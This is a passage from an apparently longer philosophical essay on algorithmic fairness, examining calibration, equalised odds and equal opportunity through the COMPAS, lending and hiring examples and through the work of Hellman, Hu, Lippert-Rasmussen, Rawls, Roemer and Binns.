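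Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates by setting a lower detention threshold for white defendants and a higher one for Black defendants could harm both groups. The court would jail white defendants it should have released, and the extra crime would fall mainly on Black communities, because most violent offenders know their victims. The argument assumes that 25% is the right threshold for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a higher threshold for Black defendants could be right if detention does more harm to them or their families. But the court would then be setting the threshold because of that harm, and that threshold might not equalise the error rates.

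False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, who all had low COMPAS scores and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%, even though the police would have treated Black people worse.

Making predictions less accurate can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred their own risk estimates for Black defendants by averaging together people at high and low risk. Before the blurring, a randomly chosen Black reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen Black non-reoffender 76% of the time. The false positive rates became equal only when this figure fell to 57%, which is little better than chance. Full equalised odds would rule this out, because such a poor score would identify fewer reoffenders at the same false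 positive rate.

The objection does not justify every gap in error rates, because how many easy cases a group has depends partly on what the lender knows. Some of the group B applicants given a 40% chance of repaying will repay, and better information might have raised their scores. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data, more accurate classifiers have less of this problem. A lender that attributes a gap to the distribution of risk should therefore also be able to explain why it can't predict more accurately.

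### The risk an individual runs

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long uses the statistical point to argue about what people can justifiably complain of. Long starts from the premise that a fair decision maker gives equal weight to the risk and harm of mistakes about members of each group. With calibrated scores, it can do this by setting its threshold where the harms of the two kinds of mistake balance. If mistakes are equally harmful to both groups, the groups should have the same threshold, and their false positive rates will usually differ. Long concludes that unequal rates are not unfair in themselves. If this is right, the impossibility theorems do not require a trade-off between kinds of fairness.

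Long accepts that a person whom a court wrongly labels high-risk has a complaint, because the court made a mistake. But the group's false positive rate doesn't show that this person ran a greater risk of a mistake because of their group. In the lender example, the lender refuses 36% of group B's repayers and 13% of group A's, but neither figure is any applicant's chance of refusal. In both groups, applicants who score 0.7 are certain to get a loan, and those who score 0.4 are certain not to.

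This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a group's error rate as an individual's risk of error, but a weaker one to a reliable borrower who scores 0.4 only because the lender knows little about people in poor neighbourhoods. That borrower did face a higher risk of error than an equally reliable person elsewhere, for a reason connected with their group. The argument works if the score reflects the evidence a fair lender would have collected, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

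Long thinks the threshold for each group should reflect how much mistakes harm that group, so it can differ between groups. Someone who defends different thresholds can accept Long's argument, but has to justify them by the harm mistakes do rather than by the error rates the thresholds produce.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, starts from a similar principle but thinks error rates matter more. Her argument in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) begins with two practices that reflect different judgements about which mistake is worse. Airports search many innocent people because missing a terrorist would do so much harm, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

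Fairness requires weighing false positives against false negatives in the same way for every group. A jury would be unfair if it convicted white defendants only when their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever their guilt was more likely than not. Hellman suggests that an algorithm may be doing something similar if the ratio of its false positive rate to its false negative rate differs between groups. For COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman calls it "error ratio parity" when the ratios are equal.

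But Hellman also explains why a difference in this ratio does not prove unfairness. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, almost all of them would be innocent, and a fair court trying them would have a very different ratio from a fair court trying only people arrested on strong evidence. Similarly, the lender with the 60% threshold weighs mistakes identically in both groups, yet its ratio is 3 in group A and 0.9 in group B.

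Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to check whether the data are accurate, and whether using them would compound an earlier injustice. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison longer for this reason may be predicting correctly, but it treats them worse because they were wronged. This objection would apply even if the board's error rates were equal.

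Hellman's account also limits the argument that equalising error rates would harm Black communities. Imagine an exam taken by 100 women and 100 men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 66 | 38 |
| of these, given a C | 6 (9%) | 22 (58%) |
| Unprepared | 34 | 62 |
| of these, given an A | 20 (59%) | 5 (8%) |
| Share of A grades that go to prepared students | 75% | 76% |

Suppose an A on an exam means almost the same for both sexes, but most of the well-prepared men get a C. Suppose also that this helps other men, who now face less competition for jobs. Hellman argues that this benefit would not make the exam any fairer to the men who took it. Likewise, if COMPAS treats Black defendants unfairly, a benefit to their neighbours does not remove the unfairness, though it may still be a good reason to use the tool.

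According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. A lender could rebut that evidence by showing that it gives the same answer to people with the same chance of repaying. A second lender that had bought detailed records on group A but only postcodes for group B would find the evidence harder to rebut. Both lenders might have the same ratios, so we can't tell from the ratios alone how much either lender cares about each group.

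### Models that work worse for disadvantaged people

According to the encyclopedia, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. This standard does not require equal error rates. They are especially concerned when past injustice explains the lower accuracy, because using such a model reinforces that injustice.

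Lazar and Stone's view is compatible with Hedden's conclusion from the coin example that fairness does not require equal error rates in every possible case. Lazar and Stone say that our reasons to care about such differences depend on the history of actual groups, and need not apply in "every logically possible world". The people in room B have not been oppressed, so those reasons need not apply to them.

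The view also avoids levelling down, because making predictions worse for the advantaged group does nothing to satisfy it. But it leaves open what counts as accuracy. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending, the scores ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than white ones, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Whether the model has a serious problem therefore depends on whether accuracy is judged by the ranking or by false positives. Lazar and Stone's condition also requires a judgement about how much accuracy for one group it is reasonable to give up to help another.

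In *What's Wrong with Machine Bias*, Castro (2019) asks what is wrong with tools that reproduce past discrimination when the evidence supports their judgements. Drawing conclusions about individuals from statistics can't be the whole problem, because doctors and insurers do that too, often without wronging anyone. Castro develops a possible justification for equalising error rates in the special case of reoffending. Like several other philosophers, Castro also suggests that the right threshold may differ between people.

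Differences in harm could justify different thresholds for different groups. If a mistaken detention does more damage to someone from a group that already suffers many of them, a court should want stronger evidence before it detains that person. It would then detain fewer Black defendants who would not have reoffended. But the right adjustment would depend on the size of the harm, so it would make error rates equal only by coincidence.

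The case for strictly requiring equal error rates rests mainly on Grant's version, which assumes true chances that nobody can observe. The other arguments only give a decision maker reason to investigate a gap in error rates, improve predictions or change thresholds, especially when the group with the higher error rate is already disadvantaged.

### Whether calibration does any better

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that using an uncalibrated score looks like treating people differently because of their group. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in one group and a 50% chance in another, anyone who takes the score at face value will overestimate the chance for people in the second group with that score.

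Calibration is not enough for fairness, even if it is necessary. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and looks only at their postcodes. Suppose half the applicants from a mainly Black postcode would certainly repay and half would certainly default. The bank gives them all a score of 0.5 and refuses everyone who scores below 0.6. Its scores are calibrated, and it applies one threshold to everybody, but it has ignored the income and credit records that would have shown who would repay. Banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods in a similar way, a practice known as redlining. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient.

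Lily Hu (2024) questions whether calibration delivers even the benefit that Hedden claims for it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* gives an example in which an algorithm assigns many people a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how often the outcome occurs among people with that score in eight groups of equal size.

| | Aged 35 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
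| Black men | 80% | 100% |
| Black women | 80% | 60% |
| White men | 100% | 90% |
| White women | 60% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the average chance is 80% for both Black and white people, so the score is calibrated by race. It is also calibrated by age, but not by gender, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. We cannot tell from calibration by race which figure to use.

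What philosophers call the reference class problem arises with real risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that, in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. The scores were roughly calibrated by race, but a judge who interpreted a woman's score without considering her sex would have overestimated her risk.

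A developer could respond by calibrating the scores for more groups, including combinations such as young white women. Hu agrees that this may improve predictions, but it can't be done for every group unless the predictor is perfect, because one group consists of exactly the people about whom the predictor is wrong. And if we knew the right group to use for each person, we could look up that person's chance directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

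Hu thinks calibration loses most of its appeal if it is defended only as a protection for groups, and not as a guide to what any individual's score means. A woman whose score overstated her risk would take little comfort in hearing that scores were right on average for people of her race.

Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration by race makes two people's scores mean the same thing. It doesn't show that miscalibration is harmless, and Hu leaves open whether calibration can be justified in another way. The argument doesn't support equalised odds either. A person belongs to many groups with different false positive rates, so these rates give no more information about the individual than the calibrated scores do.

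Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also challenges calibration, by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. In an example from *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs. Past discrimination has kept women from getting experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, among both men and women.

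| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| of these, actually qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

The committee has equal error rates, but a woman it approves is much less likely to be qualified than a man it approves. Most people would still not call it biased against men. Researchers usually test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. This committee would pass that test, because changing an applicant's sex would not change its decision.

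Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that we can't hold all three of these views:

- a lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring;
- hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect;
- a lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

A defender of calibration might give up the first view. But suppose the committee starts adding five points to every man's assessment to bring the two figures closer together. If a gap remained, men could still complain of bias even though the committee was now favouring them, which Lippert-Rasmussen finds hard to believe. Giving up the second view would require explaining why fairness differs between hiring and sentencing, and he finds no convincing explanation.

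The example does not quite refute Hedden, who defends calibration only for scores that state a probability and rejects predictive parity for yes-or-no decisions. The committee states no probabilities, but an employer who relied on its judgement would want to know how likely an approved applicant was to be qualified. Of everyone it approved, 69% were qualified, a figure that understates the rate for men and greatly overstates it for women.

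The only way to correct this without learning more about the applicants is to use their sex as evidence. Hedden faces the same problem in a variation on the coins case. The coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and coins in room B a 30% chance. A predictor can then be calibrated only if it uses people's rooms. Hedden is inclined to allow this, which seems harmless with rooms, but in hiring it would mean marking women down for being women. Anyone who thinks this is unfair has a reason to deny that fairness always requires calibration.

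Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, is confident that the same standard of fairness should apply to algorithms and to hiring committees, but is less sure what it is. Perhaps, he suggests, neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the predictions. Hellman had claimed that calibration concerns what to believe about people and is a poor measure of how fairly we treat them. Loi and Heitz reply that miscalibrated scores can lead to decisions that leave one group worse off, and that providing such scores is then a form of discrimination. They think miscalibration is not unfair when the scores are used in ways that do no such harm.

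## What equality of opportunity means in political philosophy

Hardt, Price and Srebro named their weaker metric after an ideal that philosophers had debated for decades. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* explains, the ideal is opposed to caste, in which birth fixes a person's place in society. It allows hierarchy if people compete for the better positions on equal terms.

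Philosophers disagree about what equal terms are. Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, observe that every conception of equality of opportunity relies on some distinction between justified and unjustified inequalities. The equal opportunity metric also relies on such a distinction, because it allows groups to have different approval rates when they differ in Y.

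The following case shows how the main conceptions differ. Ruth and Daniel are equally talented, worked equally hard at school and now want the same technical job. Daniel's school taught the mathematics that the job requires, and Ruth's did not. The employer uses a test that accurately predicts how well people will do the job, with a pass mark of 70. Daniel scores 80 and gets the job, while Ruth scores 60. If each had gone to the other's school, Ruth would have scored 80 and Daniel 60.

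### Careers open to talents

The least demanding conception is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents". Anyone may apply for a position, and the selector judges applications on their merits and chooses the most qualified person. On this view, Ruth has no complaint, because Daniel would do the job better. She would have a complaint if the employer had refused applications from women or tested applicants on something irrelevant to the work.

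This ideal differs from the equal opportunity metric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires banks to choose borrowers by expected profit. The earlier lender that approved everyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying met this requirement but failed the metric. The encyclopedia adds that requiring employers to spare no expense in finding the best candidate would be too demanding. The metric makes no such allowance for gaps caused by poor information. Equalised odds can also conflict with careers open to talents, because it can require a lottery. The encyclopedia counts a lottery as a violation of the formal ideal unless the applicants are equally qualified or there is no affordable way to tell them apart.

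The standard objection to the formal ideal comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a society ruled by hereditary warriors. Reformers open the warrior class to anyone who passes a test of military skill. But only the children of the rich pass, because everyone else is too badly fed to develop the necessary strength. The test is open to all and measures skills that warriors need, but most people still have no real chance of passing.

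### Equal prospects for equal talent

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a stronger principle, called fair equality of opportunity. Rawls (1999) argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have "the same prospects of success" wherever they start in society. He concluded that schools should be designed to "even out class barriers".

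Rawls would therefore object to Ruth's situation. She and Daniel had the same talent and motivation, but their schooling gave them different prospects. His objection is to the school system, so no improvement in the test would resolve it.

Fully achieving this would be extremely difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whenever rich parents hired a tutor, society would have to give equally talented poor children something equivalent. A more modest version requires only that everybody has enough opportunity to become qualified. Ruth might still have a complaint under that version, since her school never taught what the job required, but a pupil whose school was adequate, though worse than Daniel's, would not.

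### Removing the effects of luck

Rawls thought fair equality of opportunity was not enough, because talent is as much a matter of luck as class is. Even willingness to make an effort depends on a person's family and circumstances. He therefore combined fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle, which permits inequalities only when they benefit the worst-off.

Other philosophers wanted to remove the effects of luck more directly. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) traces the debate after Rawls through Amartya Sen, Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen. Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of the resulting view, named it luck egalitarianism, and Binns later drew on it in discussing fairness metrics. Cohen described the aim as "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not reflect a person's own choices (quoted in Miller, *The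 Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*).

*Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson, 1989) develops a version based on the options people have when they become adults. On this version, opportunities are equal if everyone would have the same expected welfare after making the best series of choices that anyone could reasonably expect of them, and if the same is true of their second-best series, their third-best and so on.

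Luck egalitarians object to Ruth's disadvantage because she did not choose her school. They might object even if she had been lazy as a child. According to Stanford University's guide to equal opportunity for welfare, children who prefer play to schoolwork are not responsible for that choice until they reach a certain age.

Leila went to Daniel's school and worked as hard as he did, but she has less talent and also scored 60. Under fair equality of opportunity, she has no complaint. A luck egalitarian thinks she has one if she ends up worse off, since nobody chooses their talents. Luck egalitarians care about how well people's lives go overall, so the remedy could be higher pay for less skilled work rather than a job she would do badly.

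### Comparing people with others like them

The economist John Roemer made this approach easier to measure. He sorts people into "types", each made up of people with the same circumstances, such as race or their parents' income. He then judges a person's effort by how it ranks within their type, because circumstances affect how much effort people make. Opportunities are equal if people at the same rank have the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their type:

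F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

Here F(u | c, π) is the share of people of type c and rank π whose outcome is no better than u. Ruth's 60 might put her above 90% of the applicants from her school, and Daniel's 80 might do the same at his. If test scores reasonably measure effort within each school, Ruth and Daniel should have the same prospects. A classmate of Daniel's who scored 70 and ranked in the middle of their school's applicants would have a weaker claim than Ruth, despite scoring higher.

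Someone still has to decide which circumstances define a type, and Roemer suggests that societies do this democratically. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) also point out, in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, that an employer who ranks people within types still needs a way to choose between the best candidates of two types. If Ruth and Daniel have the same rank within their types and there is only one job, giving them equal prospects means tossing a coin.

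### Bottlenecks

If Williams's society sent every child to an excellent warrior academy from birth, the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin would still object, because only people with military talents could live well in that society. Fishkin is concerned with bottlenecks, the narrow places through which people must pass to reach a wide range of opportunities. He argues that a society should have many kinds of valued work and many routes into them.

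In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) apply Fishkin's theory to algorithms. A bottleneck is severe if it is both pervasive, meaning it affects many people and opportunities, and strict, meaning people who don't get through have little chance of success. Its legitimacy depends separately on how well it can be justified. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck calls for action even if it is legitimate.

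On this view, how serious Ruth's situation is depends on her other options. If other employers use different tests or would train her, the employer's test is a mild bottleneck. If the same test controls entry to most good jobs, it is a severe bottleneck, however accurately it predicts performance, and Fishkin would then object on Leila's behalf too.

### What the metric leaves out

Applying a fairness metric to this case requires more than two people. Suppose 100 people from each school apply, and half of each group have the talent and motivation to do the job if taught the mathematics. Daniel's school has prepared 40 of its 50, and Ruth's has prepared 10 of its 50. Only these 50 prepared applicants can do the job (Y = 1). The test passes 90% of those who can do the job and 10% of those who can't, whichever school they attended.

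| | Daniel's school | Ruth's school |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Talented and motivated | 50 | 50 |
| of these, able to do the job now (Y = 1) | 40 | 10 |
| **True positive rate** | 36 / 40 = 90% | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| **False positive rate** | 6 / 60 = 10% | 9 / 90 = 10% |
| **Pass rate of talented and motivated applicants** | 37 / 50 = 74% | 13 / 50 = 26% |

If school is the protected attribute, the test satisfies equalised odds and therefore equal opportunity. But talented and motivated applicants from Daniel's school are almost three times as likely to pass as those from Ruth's, which is what Rawls objected to. A more accurate test would widen the gap, and if it made no mistakes, the pass rates would be 80% and 20%.

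The metrics miss this because they compare people only after their qualifications have formed. Ruth cannot do the job now, so she has Y = 0. Equalised odds compares her with the people from Daniel's school who cannot do it either, most of whom never had her talent. Equal opportunity leaves her out because it compares only people with Y = 1.

### When the metric would match the ideal

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, identify the assumptions under which equalised odds does express Rawls's principle. They compare the benefit that a person gets from a prediction with the benefit that the person deserves. Write D for the deserved benefit, and U for the benefit received minus D. The principle then requires that people who deserve the same have the same distribution of U in every group:

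Pr(U ≤ u | A = a, D = d) = Pr(U ≤ u | A = a′, D = d)

This must hold for any two groups a and a′, any level of desert d and any amount u. If the benefit is the prediction itself, Ŷ, and people's outcomes determine what they deserve, so that D = Y, then among people with Y = 1, U is 0 for those who get a positive prediction and −1 for those who don't. Among people with Y = 0, U is 1 for those who get a positive prediction and 0 for those who don't. The distributions of U match exactly when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the condition is the same as equalised odds. Applying it only to people with D = 1 gives equal opportunity.

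Other assumptions about what people deserve and receive lead to other metrics.

| Metric | What a person deserves | What a person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | The outcome, Y | The prediction, Ŷ |
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The prediction, Ŷ |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The error, (Ŷ − Y)² |
| Equal positive and negative predictive values | The prediction, Ŷ | The outcome, Y |

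The table helps readers spot bad reasons for choosing a metric. For instance, equal accuracy treats an undeserved loan and an undeserved refusal as the same. Heidari and colleagues compare the odd-looking last row to drink-driving laws, which punish equally risky drivers equally whether or not they crash.

Their claim that the last metric is luck egalitarian in Roemer's sense is harder to accept. Their proof gives everyone with a positive prediction the same rank. In the original table, the lender approved the top 78% of group A but the top 45% of group B, so it approved an applicant in the middle of group A and refused one in the middle of group B. Roemer's method would compare those two applicants.

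The mapping also gives equalised odds weaker moral support than it may seem to. Heidari and colleagues say that for the principle to be morally acceptable, what people deserve must not depend on their circumstances. In the school case, Y does depend on circumstances, even though nobody has been mislabelled. When base rates differ, the assumption that D = Y also implies that 80% of the applicants from group A deserve a loan but only 50% of those from group B do. Anyone who defends the metric as a form of Rawls's principle has to attribute that difference to talent and ambition, not upbringing. Heidari and colleagues warn that outcomes may reflect past injustice, and say that nobody should use equalised odds on these grounds without first checking the assumption.

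Leben's *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly interprets equal opportunity as a principle of desert that counts everyone with Y = 1 as well qualified. The main objection he reports is that nobody can properly separate luck from work, since people owe their capacity for hard work partly to their parents, teachers and genes.

### Fair equality of chances

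Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, avoid this difficulty by not assuming what people deserve. They use J for whatever justifies giving one person more than another, which could be need, effort or merit. A procedure is fair only if people with the same J can expect the same benefit, U, in every socially important group:

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

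Here g and g′ are two groups and j is a value of J. If J is the outcome and U is the decision, any predictor that satisfies equalised odds meets this condition. Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that offers cash to keep children in school. If the money should go to exactly the children who would otherwise drop out, then among those children, Black and white children should have the same chance of getting it. The same should hold among children who would stay in school anyway.

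In the school case, the result depends on what J is. If J is the ability to do the job now, the test satisfies the condition, because equally qualified applicants have the same chance of passing. If J is talent and motivation, the test does not satisfy it, with pass rates of 74% and 26%. The condition can therefore establish which metric follows from a view about justice, but not which view is right. Loi and colleagues accept this, and present the condition as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. They also accept that it may rarely support any of the standard metrics in practice.

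Khan and colleagues arrange conceptions of equality of opportunity on a spectrum from formal, which rewards the qualifications people already have, to substantive, which gives people chances to develop qualifications for the future. They list equalised odds and demographic parity among attempts to put Rawls's principle into practice, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group.

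Like the belief that "we're all equal", that assumption supports demographic parity. It does not support equalised odds, which the employer's test satisfies even though it passes 42% of the applicants from one school and 18% from the other. Equalised odds belongs nearer the formal end, where Khan and colleagues also put the requirement that a test measure qualifications equally well in every group. Their example of a violation is the SAT, an American college admissions test, which overestimates the potential of students who can afford to prepare for it and underestimates that of students who can't.

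### Whether fair selection is enough

The employer could reply that it did not run Ruth's school, and that it owes applicants a fair test while the government owes them a good education. Rawls gives this reply some support, because his principles apply to society's basic institutions and not to how a particular organisation distributes goods among particular people.

The numbers also support it. The employer cannot see who would have been qualified with better teaching, so to give talented applicants from Ruth's school a 74% chance, it would have to pass a random 63 of the 90 who can't do the job. Of the 72 people it then passed from that school, 9 could do the work. As Khan and colleagues point out, employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. If the school had instead prepared 40 of its 50 talented pupils, the same test would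 have given talented applicants a 74% chance.

So the reply is convincing in the case of an ordinary employer that would have to hire people who can't do the job. But it defends equal error rates as a standard of fair selection, and the name "equal opportunity" suggests much more.

The reply is less convincing when the employer could help at little cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar dispute about laws that restrict hiring practices which disproportionately exclude protected groups. Critics say these laws unfairly make employers pay for a problem that society as a whole should fix. The encyclopedia answers that someone especially well placed to do a lot of good at small expense can sometimes have a duty to do it. If two weeks of training would teach Ruth the missing mathematics, the employer can't excuse itself by pointing out that her school should have taught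 it. Khan and colleagues suggest that an employer could set the minimum standard it needs, choose by lottery among everyone who meets it, and train the people it hires.

Selection also affects qualifications. This is obvious for universities, and Khan and colleagues recommend that universities compare applicants with others from similar circumstances, as Roemer proposed. Jobs also provide training and experience, so Daniel will be even better qualified than Ruth the next time they compete. Likewise, a lender that charges a risky borrower a very high interest rate makes default more likely, and a default damages the borrower's credit record. Khan and colleagues cite Anderson's term "discrimination laundering" for a related problem, in which one employer illegally denies someone training because of race and another can later legally reject that person for lacking it.

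The reply is weakest when many organisations select people in the same way. Jain and colleagues report that more than 30% of the hundred largest American companies use the same service to screen job applications. A screening service that rejects Ruth for dozens of employers has much more influence over her life than one employer with its own test, and is closer to the kind of basic institution Rawls had in mind.

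## Binns's argument that fairness metrics rest on contested moral choices

Whether an employer owes Ruth more than an accurate test is a moral question that calculating error rates cannot settle. Reuben Binns argues that choosing a fairness metric means taking a position on several such questions. He begins his 2018 paper, *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, by asking what makes some algorithmic decisions wrong.

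### Why discrimination does not explain the problem

The obvious answer is that the algorithm discriminates. Binns considers two accounts of what makes discrimination wrong and finds that neither fits algorithms well.

On mental state accounts, discrimination is wrong because of what the decision maker thinks of the people affected. An employer who rejects women out of contempt, for example, wrongs them because of that contempt. Binns assumes that machines are not conscious, in which case software cannot feel contempt for anyone. These accounts may still apply to the people behind the software. A developer could build in a bias on purpose or carelessly ignore a disparity, and a model can learn from decisions that prejudiced managers made. But the accounts offer little basis for judging a well-meaning developer whose model approves fewer loans for one group.

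Another account holds that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Suppose an employer has read that smokers are less productive, and turns down a smoker who would have worked hard. The applicant can object to being judged by how other smokers behave. By this standard, using almost any predictive model wrongs the people it assesses, because the model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded features.

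Binns draws on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to argue that this account rules out too much. An employer that replaced the question about smoking with a productivity test would still be generalising from how people with similar scores had performed. Perhaps people object only to crude generalisations, in which case a more accurate predictor would address much of their objection. The account also doesn't explain why generalising about race seems so much worse than generalising about smokers.

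Binns instead explains what can be wrong with algorithmic decisions by turning to egalitarianism, the view that people are fundamentally equal and that society should avoid or correct certain inequalities. He moves on from accounts of discrimination a little too quickly, because some philosophers think discrimination is wrong when it harms people, and that account applies to software as easily as to an employer. But his later argument doesn't depend on ruling out every account of discrimination, only on the claim that egalitarian concerns matter too.

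### Fairness as a placeholder

Binns proposes that "fairness", as machine learning researchers use the word, is "a placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations", so two researchers can both call a system unfair but object to different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the literature on algorithmic fairness as having "a hole at its very center", because scholars often don't explain what they think fairness requires and so talk past one another.

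Egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of. Some say welfare, some say resources, and some say capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do. Others care more about equal political standing. A loan mainly affects someone's resources, while a ban from an online discussion may affect their welfare or capabilities more directly. Most fairness metrics count a positive prediction as worth the same to everyone. Binns thinks that may be safe for a job offer, but not for a system that recommends things to people with different tastes. If one group wants what the system recommends and another does not, recommending it equally often to both does not benefit them equally.

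The right standard may also differ between areas of life. Binns takes this idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who called these areas "spheres of justice". Most people accept that an employer may test job applicants, but not that a state may test people before letting them vote, even if everyone has an equal opportunity to take the test. The right to vote, unlike a job, should not depend on talent and effort. Binns therefore suggests that equal opportunity may suit decisions about whom to interview for a job, while airport security may call for demographic parity. Even if one group of travellers did pose a greater risk, searching its members more often could damage social solidarity.

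The airport example gives little help in choosing between those two metrics. Suppose that at most one traveller in 100,000 in any group carries a weapon. If Y = 1 means being harmless, equal opportunity requires the airport to let the same share of harmless travellers from each group through without a search. Almost everyone is harmless, so the shares of each group that it searches could differ by no more than one in 100,000. Both metrics conflict much more with a policy of searching everyone whose calibrated risk score is above a fixed threshold, which could mean searching one group far more often. Ordinary practice supports Binns on that question. As the encyclopedia points out, airports scan everybody's bags although some travellers pose more risk than others, and people tend to regard this as fair.

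The appeal to spheres also needs a separate argument for each boundary between them. Lippert-Rasmussen looked for a reason why fairness should require calibration in sentencing but not in hiring, and found none that convinced him. Assigning hiring to economic justice and sentencing to civil justice doesn't explain the difference. Binns does give a reason in the case of voting, and anyone defending different metrics for courts and employers would have to give one too.

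Binns also uses COMPAS to discuss luck and choice. The public argument was about race, but he thinks luck egalitarians would also object to scoring people on their family, social circle or neighbourhood, because people often don't choose these. The objection would stand even if these things had no connection with race. An oblivious measure cannot detect this problem, because it does not depend on which features a predictor uses. It is also not always fair to hold people's choices against them. Someone might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to help the people who live there, and Binns suggests that such a choice may deserve protection from a higher risk score.

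Some egalitarians object to the way an inequality arose rather than to the inequality itself. Binns quotes Lippert-Rasmussen on racial profiling: "Statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act." If race helps to predict crime, this may be partly because of things the white majority does or fails to do, so the majority can't simply cite the statistic to justify profiling. In the COMPAS case, this directs attention to why the base rates differ. Binns accepts that the answer would not by itself determine which metric to use. (His paper misdescribes the conflict at this point, by saying that unequal base rates rule out having both equal false positive rates and equal overall accuracy. A predictor that is right about 80% of reoffenders and 80% of non-reoffenders in every group has both. What it can't have is predictive parity.)

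Finally, some complaints do not concern decisions about particular people. The encyclopedia cites a study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return a result related to an arrest record. Binns's main example is word embeddings, numerical representations of words that programs learn from large collections of text, along with the gender stereotypes in it. The embeddings themselves do not make decisions about people, so there are no error rates to equalise. Binns compares the problem to a country's duty to represent all its official languages, which need not depend on showing that any individual speaker has lost out. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, also argues that the field needs to look beyond equality of opportunity, and draws on philosophers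 such as Anderson who care about whether people can relate to one another as equals.

### The argument step by step

Binns does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to this:

1. Plausible fairness metrics conflict in most real cases.
2. Someone therefore has to choose between them before developers can measure or reduce unfairness.
3. The right choice depends on what a decision distributes, which sphere it belongs to, what people are responsible for, and how any disparity arose.
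4. Egalitarians disagree about these matters, and the data often lack the facts that would help to resolve them.
5. So no metric suits every context, and a system that satisfies one may still be unfair.

The facts missing in step 4 can be very basic. Developers may not know which protected groups people belong to, let alone what they have lived through or how far they were responsible for it.

Binns's argument counts against letting a metric take the place of a moral judgement. He never says that metrics are worthless, and his remarks about jobs and airports assume that a metric can help when it suits the context.

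The argument depends most on step 3, the claim that what fairness requires actually varies by context. Disagreement alone would not support the conclusion, because people can disagree about a question that has one right answer. If fairness required calibration everywhere, those who denied it would be wrong, and calibration would suit every context. Binns's best evidence that the requirements vary is the contrast between jobs and votes.

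The conclusion depends less on step 1. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, discuss the philosopher Otto Sahlgren, who is cautiously optimistic about the impossibility results and approaches them by asking what it means for a goal to be feasible. But even if the metrics never conflicted, a luck egalitarian would still object to a risk tool that satisfied all of them but gave people higher scores because a parent had gone to prison.

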